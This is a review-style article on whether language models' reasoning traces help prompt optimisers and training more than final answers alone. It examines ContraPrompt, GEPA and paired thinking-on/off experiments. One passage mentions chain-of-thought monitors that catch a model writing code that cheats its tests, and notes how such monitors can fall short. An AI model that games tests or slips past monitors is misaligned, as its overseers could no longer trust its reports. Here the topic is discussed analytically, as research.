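# Whether reasoning traces help improve language models more than final answers alone: evidence from failed and successful attempts at the same problem

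## Reasoning traces, final answers and what counts as a usable signal

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before answering a question, many current models write out intermediate work, in which they restate the problem, try a calculation, check it, and sometimes drop it and start again. This work is the model's *reasoning trace*, or trace for short. The model then gives a final answer, which a person or a program can score by comparing it with the correct one.

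*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) defines the trace as every token between the markers that open and close the model's thinking, and the response as the rest. The trace is often much longer than the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models with rewards, reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 outputs an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers of at most three digits.

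People who want to improve a model can use only its final answers and their scores, which are short and easy to process, or they can also study its reasoning traces. The traces are worth the extra work only if they contain information that helps improve the model and is missing from the answers and scores.

A reasoning trace is different from the worked solution that a model often includes in its final response. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies the steps in both by the kind of mental work they involve, using a scheme from teaching. Steps that evaluate earlier work make up 18.8% of the traces but only 5.4% of the worked solutions, where nearly three quarters of the steps recall or apply facts. A reader who sees only the worked solution therefore misses most of the checking and second thoughts. An *execution log* is broader than a trace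 because it records the whole run, including prompts, calls to outside tools, their outputs and any stored state. This matters for models that act as agents, because the fault may lie outside the reasoning. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes from a review of 164 scholarly works and a body of practitioners' records that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

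### Two attempts at one problem

In a short word problem, Ana cycles to a library 6 km from her home, stays for 20 minutes, and cycles back by the same road, riding at 12 km/h both ways. For how many minutes is she away? Each ride takes 30 minutes, so the correct answer is 80.

Suppose a model tries the problem twice and answers 50 the first time and 80 the second. Someone who sees only the answers and their scores learns that 80 is right and that 50 is half an hour too short. At least three mistakes would produce an answer of 50. The model may have left out the ride home, taken 6 km as the length of the round trip, or doubled the distance to 12 km but wrongly doubled the speed too. Each mistake calls for different advice, and the reader can't tell from the answer alone which one the model made.

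The failed trace settles the matter. It has four steps:

| Step in the failed trace | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|
| The library is 6 km from home. | Yes |
| At 12 km/h, 6 km takes 30 minutes. | Yes |
| So Ana rides for 30 minutes in all. | No: the ride home is missing |
| 30 + 20 = 50, so she is away for 50 minutes. | The sum is right, the conclusion wrong |

The failed trace uses the correct distance and speed but leaves out the return journey. The successful trace starts with the same two steps and continues: "She also has to ride home, which takes another 30 minutes." Comparing the two traces suggests a rule that could help with other problems, such as listing every leg of a journey before adding up the time.

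The right-hand column holds *step labels*, which mark whether each step is correct. An *outcome label* is a single mark for the whole attempt, here "wrong". Step labels take more work and, as the last row shows, also need a convention, because annotators must decide whether a valid sum built on an earlier error counts as a mistake. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a study of models that predict what a program will do, three authors independently marked where each failed trace first went wrong and why the reasoning as a whole failed.

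### Three kinds of feedback

Researchers use "trace against answer" for two different comparisons because there are three kinds of feedback. The table shows what each kind would look like for the failed attempt.

| Feedback | What the reader receives | What the reader must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and scores | 50; wrong | What kind of mistake the model made, and where |
| Traces with outcome labels | All four steps; wrong | Which step is at fault |
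| Traces with step labels | All four steps, each with its own mark; wrong | What general lesson to draw |

"Reader" here means the person, second language model or training algorithm that studies the attempts. *Answer-level feedback* is the top row, and *trace-level feedback* covers the other two.

The field's terms make it easy to miss the difference between them. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) formally defines "outcome supervision" as giving the learner pairs (τ, R), where τ is the complete trace and R is a single mark for success or failure. "Process supervision" adds a mark for every step. Both learners see the whole trace, and only the labels differ. Withholding the trace from a model that writes advice tests a different comparison, between the top and middle rows of the table. Evidence that step labels help more than outcome labels therefore does not show that reading traces helps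 more than reading answers, or vice versa.

### Why a trace cannot hold less, and why it can still fail to help

Information theory gives the simplest argument in favour of traces. Let Z be whatever needs fixing in the model, T the trace and A the answer. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures, in bits, how much a reader's uncertainty about Z falls on learning A. For a reader who sees both trace and answer,

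I(Z; T, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; T | A) ≥ I(Z; A),

because the last term of the sum, the information that the trace adds once the answer is known, is never negative.

In the cycling problem, suppose there is a fourth possible mistake, forgetting the 20 minutes in the library, which would give the answer 60, and that all four mistakes are equally likely. The reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which mistake the model made. The final answer separates only the fourth mistake from the other three, which removes about 0.81 bits on average. A trace that makes the mistake plain removes the remaining 1.19 bits. The trace would add nothing if every mistake led to a different wrong answer, or if the model's written steps had no connection with the mistake it made.

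The inequality holds for a reader with unlimited computing power, which no real reader has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's theory the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods the reader can run. The usable information a trace carries about Z is how much the error in predicting Z falls when the reader goes from the best method in V without the trace to the best method in V with it. On this definition, processing can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes the message readable. Similarly, a good summary of a trace can give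 a limited reader more usable information than the trace itself.

Usable information in this sense is also never negative, provided that the reader can ignore the extra input and predict as if it were absent, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. A language model may be unable to ignore 20,000 tokens of confidently stated but mistaken algebra in its prompt. The definition also assumes that the reader uses the best method available to it, which a model following a one-paragraph instruction may not do. So a trace can make a real reader's predictions worse, even though it cannot reduce the information available.

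Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reach a similar result for monitors, which are models that read traces to catch misbehaviour such as code that cheats its tests. An ideal monitor never loses accuracy by seeing the trace in addition to the prompt. A practical monitor can fall short of this by misjudging what output the trace leads to or whether that output counts as misbehaviour. Similarly, a model that reads traces to write advice may fail to follow the reasoning, or may follow it and draw the wrong lesson. Only experiments can therefore settle whether a particular reader can use traces for improvement on a particular task.

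### From feedback to a better model

*Credit assignment* means working out which steps were responsible for success or failure. Outcome labels leave most of this problem unsolved, especially when traces are long. Emadi proves that, under certain assumptions, the evidence an outcome gives about a step shrinks by at least a constant factor with every later step, so the number of attempts needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one of his examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places before the answer if a tenth of the signal is lost at each step, but only about 32 places if three tenths are lost. The bound applies to a learner whose only evidence about correctness is the outcome. But a reader who knows that people usually ride home from the library can spot the error in Ana's problem from a single trace, without labels.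 Trace-level feedback without step labels relies on this ability to judge steps by reading them.

*Prompt optimisation* improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) describes early methods as a search by score, which generates many candidate prompts, tests them and keeps the best without examining why one beat another. In later methods, a language model reads runs of the task, diagnoses what went wrong and revises the instructions. A *rule extractor* is a model that reads attempts in this way and writes a general instruction from them. *GEPA* (2025), which introduces a prominent method of this kind, argues that reflection in words draws on what language models already know about language, and so can make better use of each run than standard reinforcement learning.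 In prompt optimisation, the experimenter decides what the extractor sees and can therefore withhold the trace completely.

*Weight training* changes the model itself, which makes the trace harder to withhold. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt's reward minus the group's average becomes its "advantage". If the two attempts at Ana's problem form a group with rewards 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. As Zhang explains, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. The update therefore acts on every word of both traces, even though the rewards depended only on the answers. In the failed attempt, it discourages the correct step "6 km takes 30 minutes" along with the omission. The successful attempt contains the same step, so the opposite effects on that step largely cancel,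 and the remaining effect is mainly at the point where the attempts differ. Other algorithms assign credit differently. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going at each token, while DPO learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. When researchers compare answers and traces in weight training, they usually compare scoring each step with scoring only the outcome.

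### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers cannot tell from a better score alone why an optimisation method worked. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that treat written criticism as a counterpart to the gradients of ordinary training. The methods often raised performance, but the analogy did not accurately explain how they behaved. To find out whether the reasoning trace causes an improvement, researchers need an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a method and measures how much performance drops.

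An ablation of the trace should remove only the trace's text. The attempts, answers, scores and outcome labels should stay the same, as should the rule extractor, the number of candidate prompts, the method of choosing among them and the test questions. Removing the trace also makes the extractor's input much shorter, and an experimenter can check the effect of length by substituting a trace of similar length from an unrelated problem. An instruction written for traces, such as "find the step where the reasoning changed", makes no sense without them, so an answer-only version that keeps it is at a disadvantage.

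The result also depends on the system's other components. Vassilyev and colleagues tested a component that runs each task a second time and has the agent note which of its written guidelines it consulted. On a set of web-research questions, adding this component to a basic optimiser lowered one model's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.3%, but removing it from their full system also lowered accuracy, from 51.3% to 41.3%. Neither change measures how useful annotated traces are in general.

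*Paired attempts*, one failed and one successful at the same input, remove the most obvious confound. Failures on hard problems and successes on easy ones would differ mostly because the problems differ. Faisal and colleagues ran each model on the same example with its thinking mode off and on, keeping the prompt template, expected answer and scoring fixed. They collected the cases where thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one and those where it did the reverse. Pairing limits coverage because inputs on which the model always fails or always succeeds yield no pairs.

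Paired attempts can also differ in more than their reasoning. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) pairs a failed attempt with a retry that follows an error message, so the model has information on the second attempt that it lacked on the first. Vassilyev and colleagues avoid this by running a task several times under identical instructions and comparing the runs that passed with those that failed.

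Even then, a failure followed by a success can be due to chance. If a model solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, a quarter of all pairs will be a failure followed by a success, even if nothing the experimenter changed between attempts had any effect. An extractor that reads such a pair will still find some difference to write a rule about. Collecting reversals in both directions, as Faisal and colleagues do, at least shows how large this effect is.

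The same caution applies when researchers compare two finished methods. Testing both on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which analysing scores as pairs reduces the variance by a third when their correlation is 0.5. But a model's answers to one question also vary from run to run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing and about 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The web-research test that Vassilyev and colleagues used has 150 questions, so by these thresholds the drop of 3.7 points could easily be chance, while the drop of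 10 is harder to attribute to chance.

Finding a difference between two traces also doesn't show that the difference decided the outcome. To test that, Zhang describes a stricter comparison, which restores the state just before a step, tries two versions of the step, and runs everything afterwards under the same conditions. For Ana's problem, the experimenter would stop the failed attempt after its second step, add the ride home in one set of continuations and leave it out in another, and count the correct answers in each. However, Zhang proves that text records alone cannot always replace this experiment. When something outside the record influences both the step and the result, two situations can produce identical records even though the step helps in one and harms in the other.

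## ContraPrompt: rules drawn from a failed attempt and a successful retry

ContraPrompt is a prompt optimiser that uses questions a model gets wrong at first and then right on a retry. A second model compares the two reasoning traces and writes a rule based on what changed. Rishav and colleagues at Vizops AI published the method in April 2026 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When they showed the second model only the final answers, the method scored no better, on average, than a version that did not pair attempts at all. They concluded that the useful information is in the traces.

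Other optimisers had already used contrasts between good and bad results. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, by Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, draws lessons from how prompts that perform well differ from those that perform badly. ContraPrompt instead compares two attempts at the same question, made by the same model with the same basic prompt.

### From a pair of traces to a rule

Each round starts with 50 training questions in three of the four main experiments and 100 in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answers each question at temperature 1.0, so its answers to the same prompt vary between attempts. When an answer falls short, the program adds feedback about the error to the prompt and Haiku tries again, for up to three attempts in all.

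The program then pairs the best and worst attempts at each question if their scores differ by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, this threshold has no effect because two scores are either equal or a full point apart. On tasks with partial credit, it is so low that a pair can consist of two poor attempts, one slightly better than the other.

The rule extractor is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. It reads both traces and writes a rule describing a step that the better attempt took and the worse one left out. For questions on which every attempt failed, Sonnet has no better attempt to learn from, so it looks for patterns across the failures. Rishav and colleagues consider this fallback weaker because the model learns from failures what to avoid but not what to do instead.

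Sonnet next arranges the rules in a tree with at most two levels of branches. Some rules apply to every question, and others apply only when the question has some visible feature, such as asking for facts from several paragraphs. In a separate experiment on labelling the numbers in company filings, with 139 possible labels, the finished tree had 14 general rules and 65 conditional ones on 11 branches. The program inserts the tree into Haiku's prompt, scores the new prompt, and keeps it if it scores higher than the best one so far. The program runs for at most 15 rounds and stops early after three rounds without improvement.

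The main worked example comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, finding where a film's director was born might require one paragraph for the director's name and another for the birthplace. In the failed attempt, Haiku combined its facts without recording where each came from. On the retry, it named the source paragraph for each fact before combining them. Under Sonnet's rule, the model should do the same whenever a question draws on several paragraphs.

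Rules from other tasks are similarly specific. One rule for science questions is to check that the units and size of an intermediate result make physical sense before going on. Another, for puzzles in which objects change places, is to write out the full arrangement after every swap. A final answer would not normally show whether the model had taken these steps, so these rules are the most intuitive evidence that the extractor needs the traces.

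### How GEPA uses traces

Rishav and colleagues compare ContraPrompt with GEPA, which also reads traces but does not pair attempts at the same question. GEPA maintains a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one and runs it on three different training questions. A reflection model receives the prompt and the trace, score and written feedback for each run, identifies what led to the good and bad results, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three questions, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

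To pick the next prompt to revise, GEPA finds which prompts did best on each validation question and favours those that lead on many of them. A prompt that handles one kind of question unusually well can therefore remain a candidate despite a mediocre average score, and later revisions can build on it. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

The three runs concern different questions, so the reflection model has to infer from a failed trace and the feedback what a better attempt would have looked like. ContraPrompt's extractor is given an example of a better attempt.

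*GEPA* also contains a well-known comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on scores. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the average score over six tasks rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA needed between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task, and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's lead may not come from traces alone, because it also received more informative feedback on some tasks. On HotpotQA and on HoVer, a fact-checking task, GEPA's written feedback named the documents that the system still needed to find, while GRPO received only a number. GEPA's leads were largest on those two tasks, at 19.0 and 13.7 points, and together they make up more than 90% of its total lead across the six. On the two mathematics tests, which have no missing documents to name, GEPA was 0.7 points ahead on one and 6 points behind on the other.

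Another difference is that GEPA rewrites instructions while GRPO adjusts weights. In these runs GRPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but the gap between the two methods was similar on a version of HoVer where GRPO trained all the weights. GEPA's search procedure also contributes a good deal. On four of the tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, but by only 6.1 when it always revised the best-scoring prompt, even though the reflection model still received traces and feedback. Measuring what the traces contribute would require running GEPA with the same search and feedback but without the traces.

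### ContraPrompt against GEPA

The comparison with GEPA covers four benchmarks: HotpotQA; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each; GDPR-Bench, in which the model identifies breaches of European data-protection law in Android app code; and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle. For every method, Haiku 4.5 answered each question in one call with one system prompt. GEPA's own HotpotQA experiments used a system with four components, so those scores are not comparable with these.

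| Benchmark and measure | Test questions | Plain prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt | Lead over GEPA, in points | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, token F1 | 200 | 25.02 | 39.77 | 48.06 | 8.29 | 20.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 98 | 63.27 | 67.35 | 74.49 | 7.14 | 10.6% |
| GDPR-Bench, macro F1 | 687 | 10.12 | 12.15 | 14.36 | 2.21 | 18.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, exact match | 540 | 26.11 | 87.59 | 88.33 | 0.74 | 0.85% |

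Token F1 gives partial credit for the words an answer shares with the correct one. Macro F1 averages the category scores, so a rare kind of breach counts as much as a common one.

ContraPrompt leads on all four benchmarks, but some of the leads are only a few questions. On GPQA Diamond, the model answered 66 questions correctly with GEPA's prompt and 73 with ContraPrompt's. On BIG-Bench Hard, the lead is four questions out of 540. Rishav and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and the accuracy figures all correspond to whole numbers of questions, which is consistent with a single run of each method.

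A lead of seven questions out of 98 could easily be luck if we treat the two scores as independent, because the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points. Comparing the methods question by question could give a firmer result, depending on how often each was right where the other was wrong. If ContraPrompt's prompt gained nine questions and lost two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time. Even two losses would therefore be enough for the lead to miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

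Other groups' repeated runs give a rough idea of how much ContraPrompt's HotpotQA score might vary by chance. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with three random seeds on each of two models. Its score on 300 HotpotQA test questions had a standard deviation of 4.0 points with both models. If ContraPrompt varies as much, the difference between single runs of ContraPrompt and GEPA has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and ContraPrompt's lead of 8.29 points is only about one and a half times that. This estimate is loose because Zhao and colleagues used other models and a system with several components. *ESPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser, reports three runs of each method on seven benchmarks and finds GEPA steadier, with an average standard deviation of 1.81 points. If ContraPrompt's HotpotQA runs were that steady, its lead would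 be hard to attribute to chance.

ContraPrompt's way of choosing its final prompt is likely to add to the variation. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much better than the starting prompt the luckiest of k candidates will appear when none of them is really better:

expected apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

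where n is the number of questions used for choosing and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. On HotpotQA they measured values of σ between 0.18 and 0.32. With 50 questions and 15 candidates, as in a full run of ContraPrompt, the formula gives an apparent gain of 6 to 11 points from luck alone. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which successive versions of a prompt are not, so the true figure is probably lower. This luck does not inflate the scores in the table, because the test questions are separate. It does mean that another run could easily settle on a different prompt and get a different test score. The published pseudocode also scores each new prompt on the training questions that supplied the rules, which favours rules that fit those particular questions.

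Rishav and colleagues see further support in the *retry success rate*, the share of first-attempt failures that succeed on a retry. Their method needs such cases to make good pairs, so it should help most where they are common. The rate is highest on HotpotQA, at about 37%, and lowest on BIG-Bench Hard, and the four benchmarks rank in the same order by ContraPrompt's lead over GEPA in points. When they are ranked by relative lead, GPQA Diamond and GDPR-Bench swap places. The same lead in points is a larger relative lead where GEPA's score is low, and GEPA scored only 12.15 on GDPR-Bench. The order changes again when the lead is measured as the share of GEPA's shortfall from 100 that ContraPrompt removed: 22% on GPQA Diamond, 14% on HotpotQA, 6% on BIG-Bench Hard and under 3% on GDPR-Bench. Rishav and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and decline to calculate a correlation from only four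 benchmarks.

### Taking the traces away

The strongest evidence for traces comes from the ablations, in which Rishav and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the relative loss over the four benchmarks.

| Change to ContraPrompt | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| No retries and no pairs, only the analysis of failures | 16% |
| Pairs kept, but the extractor sees only final answers | 16% |
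| Rules in a plain list instead of a tree | 6% |
| No group analysis of questions that always failed | 4% |

Pairing attempts produced a 16% gain, and withholding the traces removed all of it. On this evidence, the whole benefit of a pair comes from the reasoning, and final answers alone add nothing. The comparison is direct because the failed and successful attempts remain available and only the information given to the extractor changes.

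It is still surprising that two different changes caused exactly the same average loss, and the average does not show whether the answer-only version scored lower on all four benchmarks or mainly on one. Because the losses are relative, benchmarks with lower scores also have much more influence on the average. A one-point drop on GDPR-Bench, where the full system scores 14.36, adds 1.7 percentage points to the average loss, while the same drop on BIG-Bench Hard adds less than 0.3. Each version was run only once, so an unlucky result on GDPR-Bench could shift the average noticeably.

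Removing the pairs lowered ContraPrompt's HotpotQA score by 13.8 points, the largest drop on any benchmark, to about 34.3. That is still 9 points above the plain prompt, so the analysis of failures was useful by itself. But it is more than 5 points below GEPA, which doesn't use pairs either. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GEPA falls about 11% short of the full ContraPrompt, compared with 16% for ContraPrompt without pairs. The ablation therefore shows how much pairs add to ContraPrompt's own fallback. Their advantage is smaller over a better method of reading failed traces, such as GEPA's.

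The answer-only version would also have been at a disadvantage if its extractor kept instructions written for traces. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of agents that act by writing programs, reports a mistake of this kind in its original retry instruction, which referred to a repair plan even when the prompt contained no feedback.

### Did the useful information come from the feedback?

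ContraPrompt's extractor compares a trace written without feedback to one written after feedback, so some differences will simply reflect the feedback's content.

In the HotpotQA example, the idea behind the extracted rule may have come from the feedback and only been repeated in the trace. Rishav and colleagues explain that the feedback on this benchmark steers the model towards citing its evidence explicitly. The successful traces then cite evidence, and the extracted rule tells the model to do so. If the idea came from the feedback, withholding the trace would still lower the score, as it did, but an extractor given the two answers and the text of the feedback might have written the same rule. The answer-only ablation does not show whether the idea came from the feedback or the trace, because removing the trace also removes whatever it repeated from the feedback.

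Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback is a second uncontrolled factor and describe their separation of reasoning from feedback as approximate. For future work, they propose having the model retry at temperature 1.0 without feedback and comparing the resulting change in its reasoning with the change after feedback.

Retrying without feedback would also show how many of the successes were due to luck. Suppose the 37% rate on HotpotQA counts a failure as repaired when either of two retries succeeds. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each retry, whether or not it received feedback, would repair 36% of its failures. Some rules drawn from those pairs would still be useful, since a lucky attempt can contain a good method that the model seldom uses. But the extractor could not distinguish the step that mattered from the many others that happened to change.

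Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a control of this kind with small Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 378 short programming tasks and retried its failures up to eight times. The versions of the experiment differed only in what the retry prompt added to the original task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Added to the prompt on each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
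|---|---|---|---|
| (No retries) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model appears to gain 12.2 points from test results when compared with no retries at all, but it scored 6.1 points lower with them than when it was simply asked again. Test results did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any model size. Verma attributes this to the models staying too close to the program they are shown. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh.

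These results don't carry over directly to ContraPrompt. Haiku 4.5 is a much stronger model, and Verma found that showing a failed program did less harm as first attempts got better. The experiment also didn't involve extracting rules. It does show that a model can recover from many failures without any feedback, so a high retry success rate alone doesn't show that the feedback worked. It also suggests that plain retries could supply plenty of pairs of failed and successful attempts, with traces that differ more from each other and contain no hints from the experimenter.

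*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* includes a control that would suit ContraPrompt well: besides retries without feedback, it tests retries with feedback taken from other failures at the same kind of task. Feedback on a different failure still gives the model general information about the task and keeps the prompt at a similar length. If this feedback led to equally good rules on HotpotQA, the improvement would probably come from general advice such as "cite your evidence" rather than from diagnosing the particular error.

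### The form of the answer

An optimised prompt can also raise a HotpotQA score by changing the form of the answers without changing the reasoning, because token F1 penalises every extra word. If the correct answer is two words long and the model gives it inside an eighteen-word sentence, the response includes all the correct words, but they make up only a ninth of it, so it scores 0.2. A retry that drops the other sixteen words would score 1, so it can turn a failure into a success with the same reasoning.

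On BIG-Bench Hard, Haiku scored 26% with the plain prompt and 88% with either optimised prompt. Better reasoning advice is unlikely to explain a jump of more than 60 points. More likely, the scorer, which requires an exact match, was rejecting correct answers for their wording or layout. Haiku's plain-prompt score of 25 on HotpotQA may have a similar cause.

An extractor can detect that good answers are shorter than bad ones without seeing the traces. If form did account for many of the failures, the answer-only version of ContraPrompt should have found rules about it easily, so it is harder to understand why that version gained nothing from pairs. One possible explanation is that the analysis of failures had already produced such rules, leaving only rules about reasoning for the pairs to add. That would support Rishav and colleagues' conclusion. The other is that the answer-only extractor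 worked badly, perhaps because of its instructions. Publishing each version's rules, sorted into rules about form and rules about reasoning, would help considerably in deciding between the two explanations.

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (Koh, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a formatting rule can improve scores on HotpotQA. The method, developed at LinkedIn, compares failures with successes on similar but different questions. On 500 test questions, a single change to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt raised the share of exactly correct answers from 51.4% to 60.4%, with a 95% interval of 6 to 12 points for the gain. The new instruction was to return only the shortest exact answer found in the text, with no explanation. Most of the failures that led to it were near misses in which the model had given a sentence or a description instead of a name or a year. Koh and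 colleagues think any reflection-based method would probably find such a rule. GEPA, in a light configuration with a smaller validation set, reached 57.0% on the same questions.

That 9-point gain, from an instruction about format alone, is slightly larger than ContraPrompt's lead over GEPA on HotpotQA. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the measures and models differ, but a lead of this size could come from one optimiser finding a better formatting rule.

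### Tests beyond the four benchmarks

Rishav and colleagues also used ContraPrompt to write programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. The programs can calculate the function's value at any point but don't have its formula. On 53 such functions, with 2,000 calculations allowed for each, ContraPrompt did better than a version of GEPA on 11, equally well on 41 and worse on one.

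These pairs contain no reasoning traces. The extractor compares the best and worst points that a search has found and summarises what can be learned from them about the function. On one function, an early random search landed by chance near the true minimum of −1.0, while most searches ended in a shallower dip at −0.843. The contrast led the model to write a program that looks for several dips before settling on one. This is good evidence that comparing strong and weak results can help, even when the strong result came from luck. It does not show whether traces contain more useful information than answers, because the extractor worked from the searches' results, which are closer to final answers than to reasoning. ContraPrompt's one defeat was to GEPA, which had access to the coordinates of all earlier trials. Rishav and colleagues suggest that their own rules had compressed this information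 too far.

The extractor did compare traces in the company-filings experiment, where DeepSeek-V3.1 both answered the questions and wrote the rules. ContraPrompt reached 74.9% on 441 test items, against 73.0% for GEPA and 67.2% for the unoptimised prompt. Its lead over GEPA was about nine items. Many of the rules distinguish easily confused labels, such as the amount a company has borrowed on a credit line and the most it could borrow. An extractor could probably have learned some of these distinctions from the wrong labels the model chose, but the answer-only ablation didn't test this because it covered only the four main benchmarks.

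No independent group appears to have replicated ContraPrompt as of December 2026. Work on GEPA gives some reason to expect the HotpotQA result to depend on the model. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and tested each on 500 HotpotQA questions. Neither improved, and for Qwen the optimiser returned the one-line prompt it had started from. Both models already gave short answers and broke questions into parts without being told to. On 250 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek's score rose mostly because the scorer could read more of its answers, while Qwen got more answers right. A replication of ContraPrompt would need to separate these two sources of improvement and repeat the answer-only ablation over several runs.

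Faisal and colleagues ran the closest independent test of the ablation. They withheld the traces from paired attempts at programming tasks and found that including the traces improved performance by 2.9 percentage points on average.

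## Removing the trace from paired attempts at programming tasks

Faisal and colleagues avoid the feedback that complicates ContraPrompt's pairs by having a small model answer each problem twice, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. When only one of the two answers is correct, a larger model studies the pair and suggests advice for the small model's prompt. The aim is to get some of the benefit of thinking without generating thousands of extra tokens on every problem. The first version of the paper did not settle how much the traces contribute to the advice, and a revised version tests this by withholding them.

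### From flipped answers to advice

The four small models, or students, are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B from Google. In the code generation task, they write programs for problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. In the other three tasks, they read a short program and predict its output, find an input that would produce a given output, or predict whether running it will cause an exception, an error that stops the program.

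Faisal and colleagues divide each set of problems into five parts, or folds, and test on each in turn. They use about 70% of the problems for pairs of attempts, 10% to choose between candidate prompts, and 20% for testing. For code generation, they also test on 713 older problems that are not used to write the advice.

If the student fails with thinking off and succeeds with it on, the case is an improvement and leads to advice about what to do more systematically. The reverse is a regression and leads to a warning, for instance against making unsupported assumptions or changing the required output format.

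For each flipped case, the teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the problem, the correct answer, both responses, their scores and the trace from the thinking attempt. It explains why the reasoning seems to have helped or hurt, points to the supporting evidence and suggests an instruction. GPT-5.4 then combines the suggestions into three candidate prompts, and the program keeps the one with the best average score across both modes on the validation problems.

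In one exception-prediction case, a program checks whether each item in its input is less than zero. The input is the text "aaa", and Python can't compare a letter with a number, so the program stops with a TypeError. The student identified this only with thinking on. The teacher suggested checking that each operation suits the type of its data before deciding whether the program will run. The final prompt gave broader advice to trace the program in order and find the first operation that can fail. With that prompt and thinking off, the student correctly predicted a TypeError for a test program that compares an empty string with zero.

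### How much the advice helped

With thinking off, the advice raised the score in 15 of 16 combinations of student and task, by 3.5 percentage points on average. Ten of the gains were statistically significant at the 5% level, without a correction for the 16 comparisons.

| Gain with thinking off, in points | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
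| Exception prediction | 11.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Input prediction | 2.0 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Output prediction | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The largest gains are on exception prediction, where some of the improvement may be possible without traces. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), the source of the problems, found that models given a benchmark's standard prompt did much worse on programs that raise exceptions. Changing the prompt to address exceptions helped. A student model that does not account for possible crashes could therefore benefit from any reminder that the program might crash.

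Turning on thinking raised the Qwen students' scores by about 21 points on average, but the Gemma students' scores by only about 4. The advice recovered roughly a fifth of that gain for Qwen and about two thirds for Gemma. Compared with thinking, the advice used 76.7% fewer output tokens for Qwen and 36.0% fewer for Gemma.

On exception prediction, thinking left Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy almost unchanged at about 71.5%, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Advice from these pairs still raised the model's score to 73.9%. Pairs can therefore lead to useful advice even when thinking has no overall advantage.

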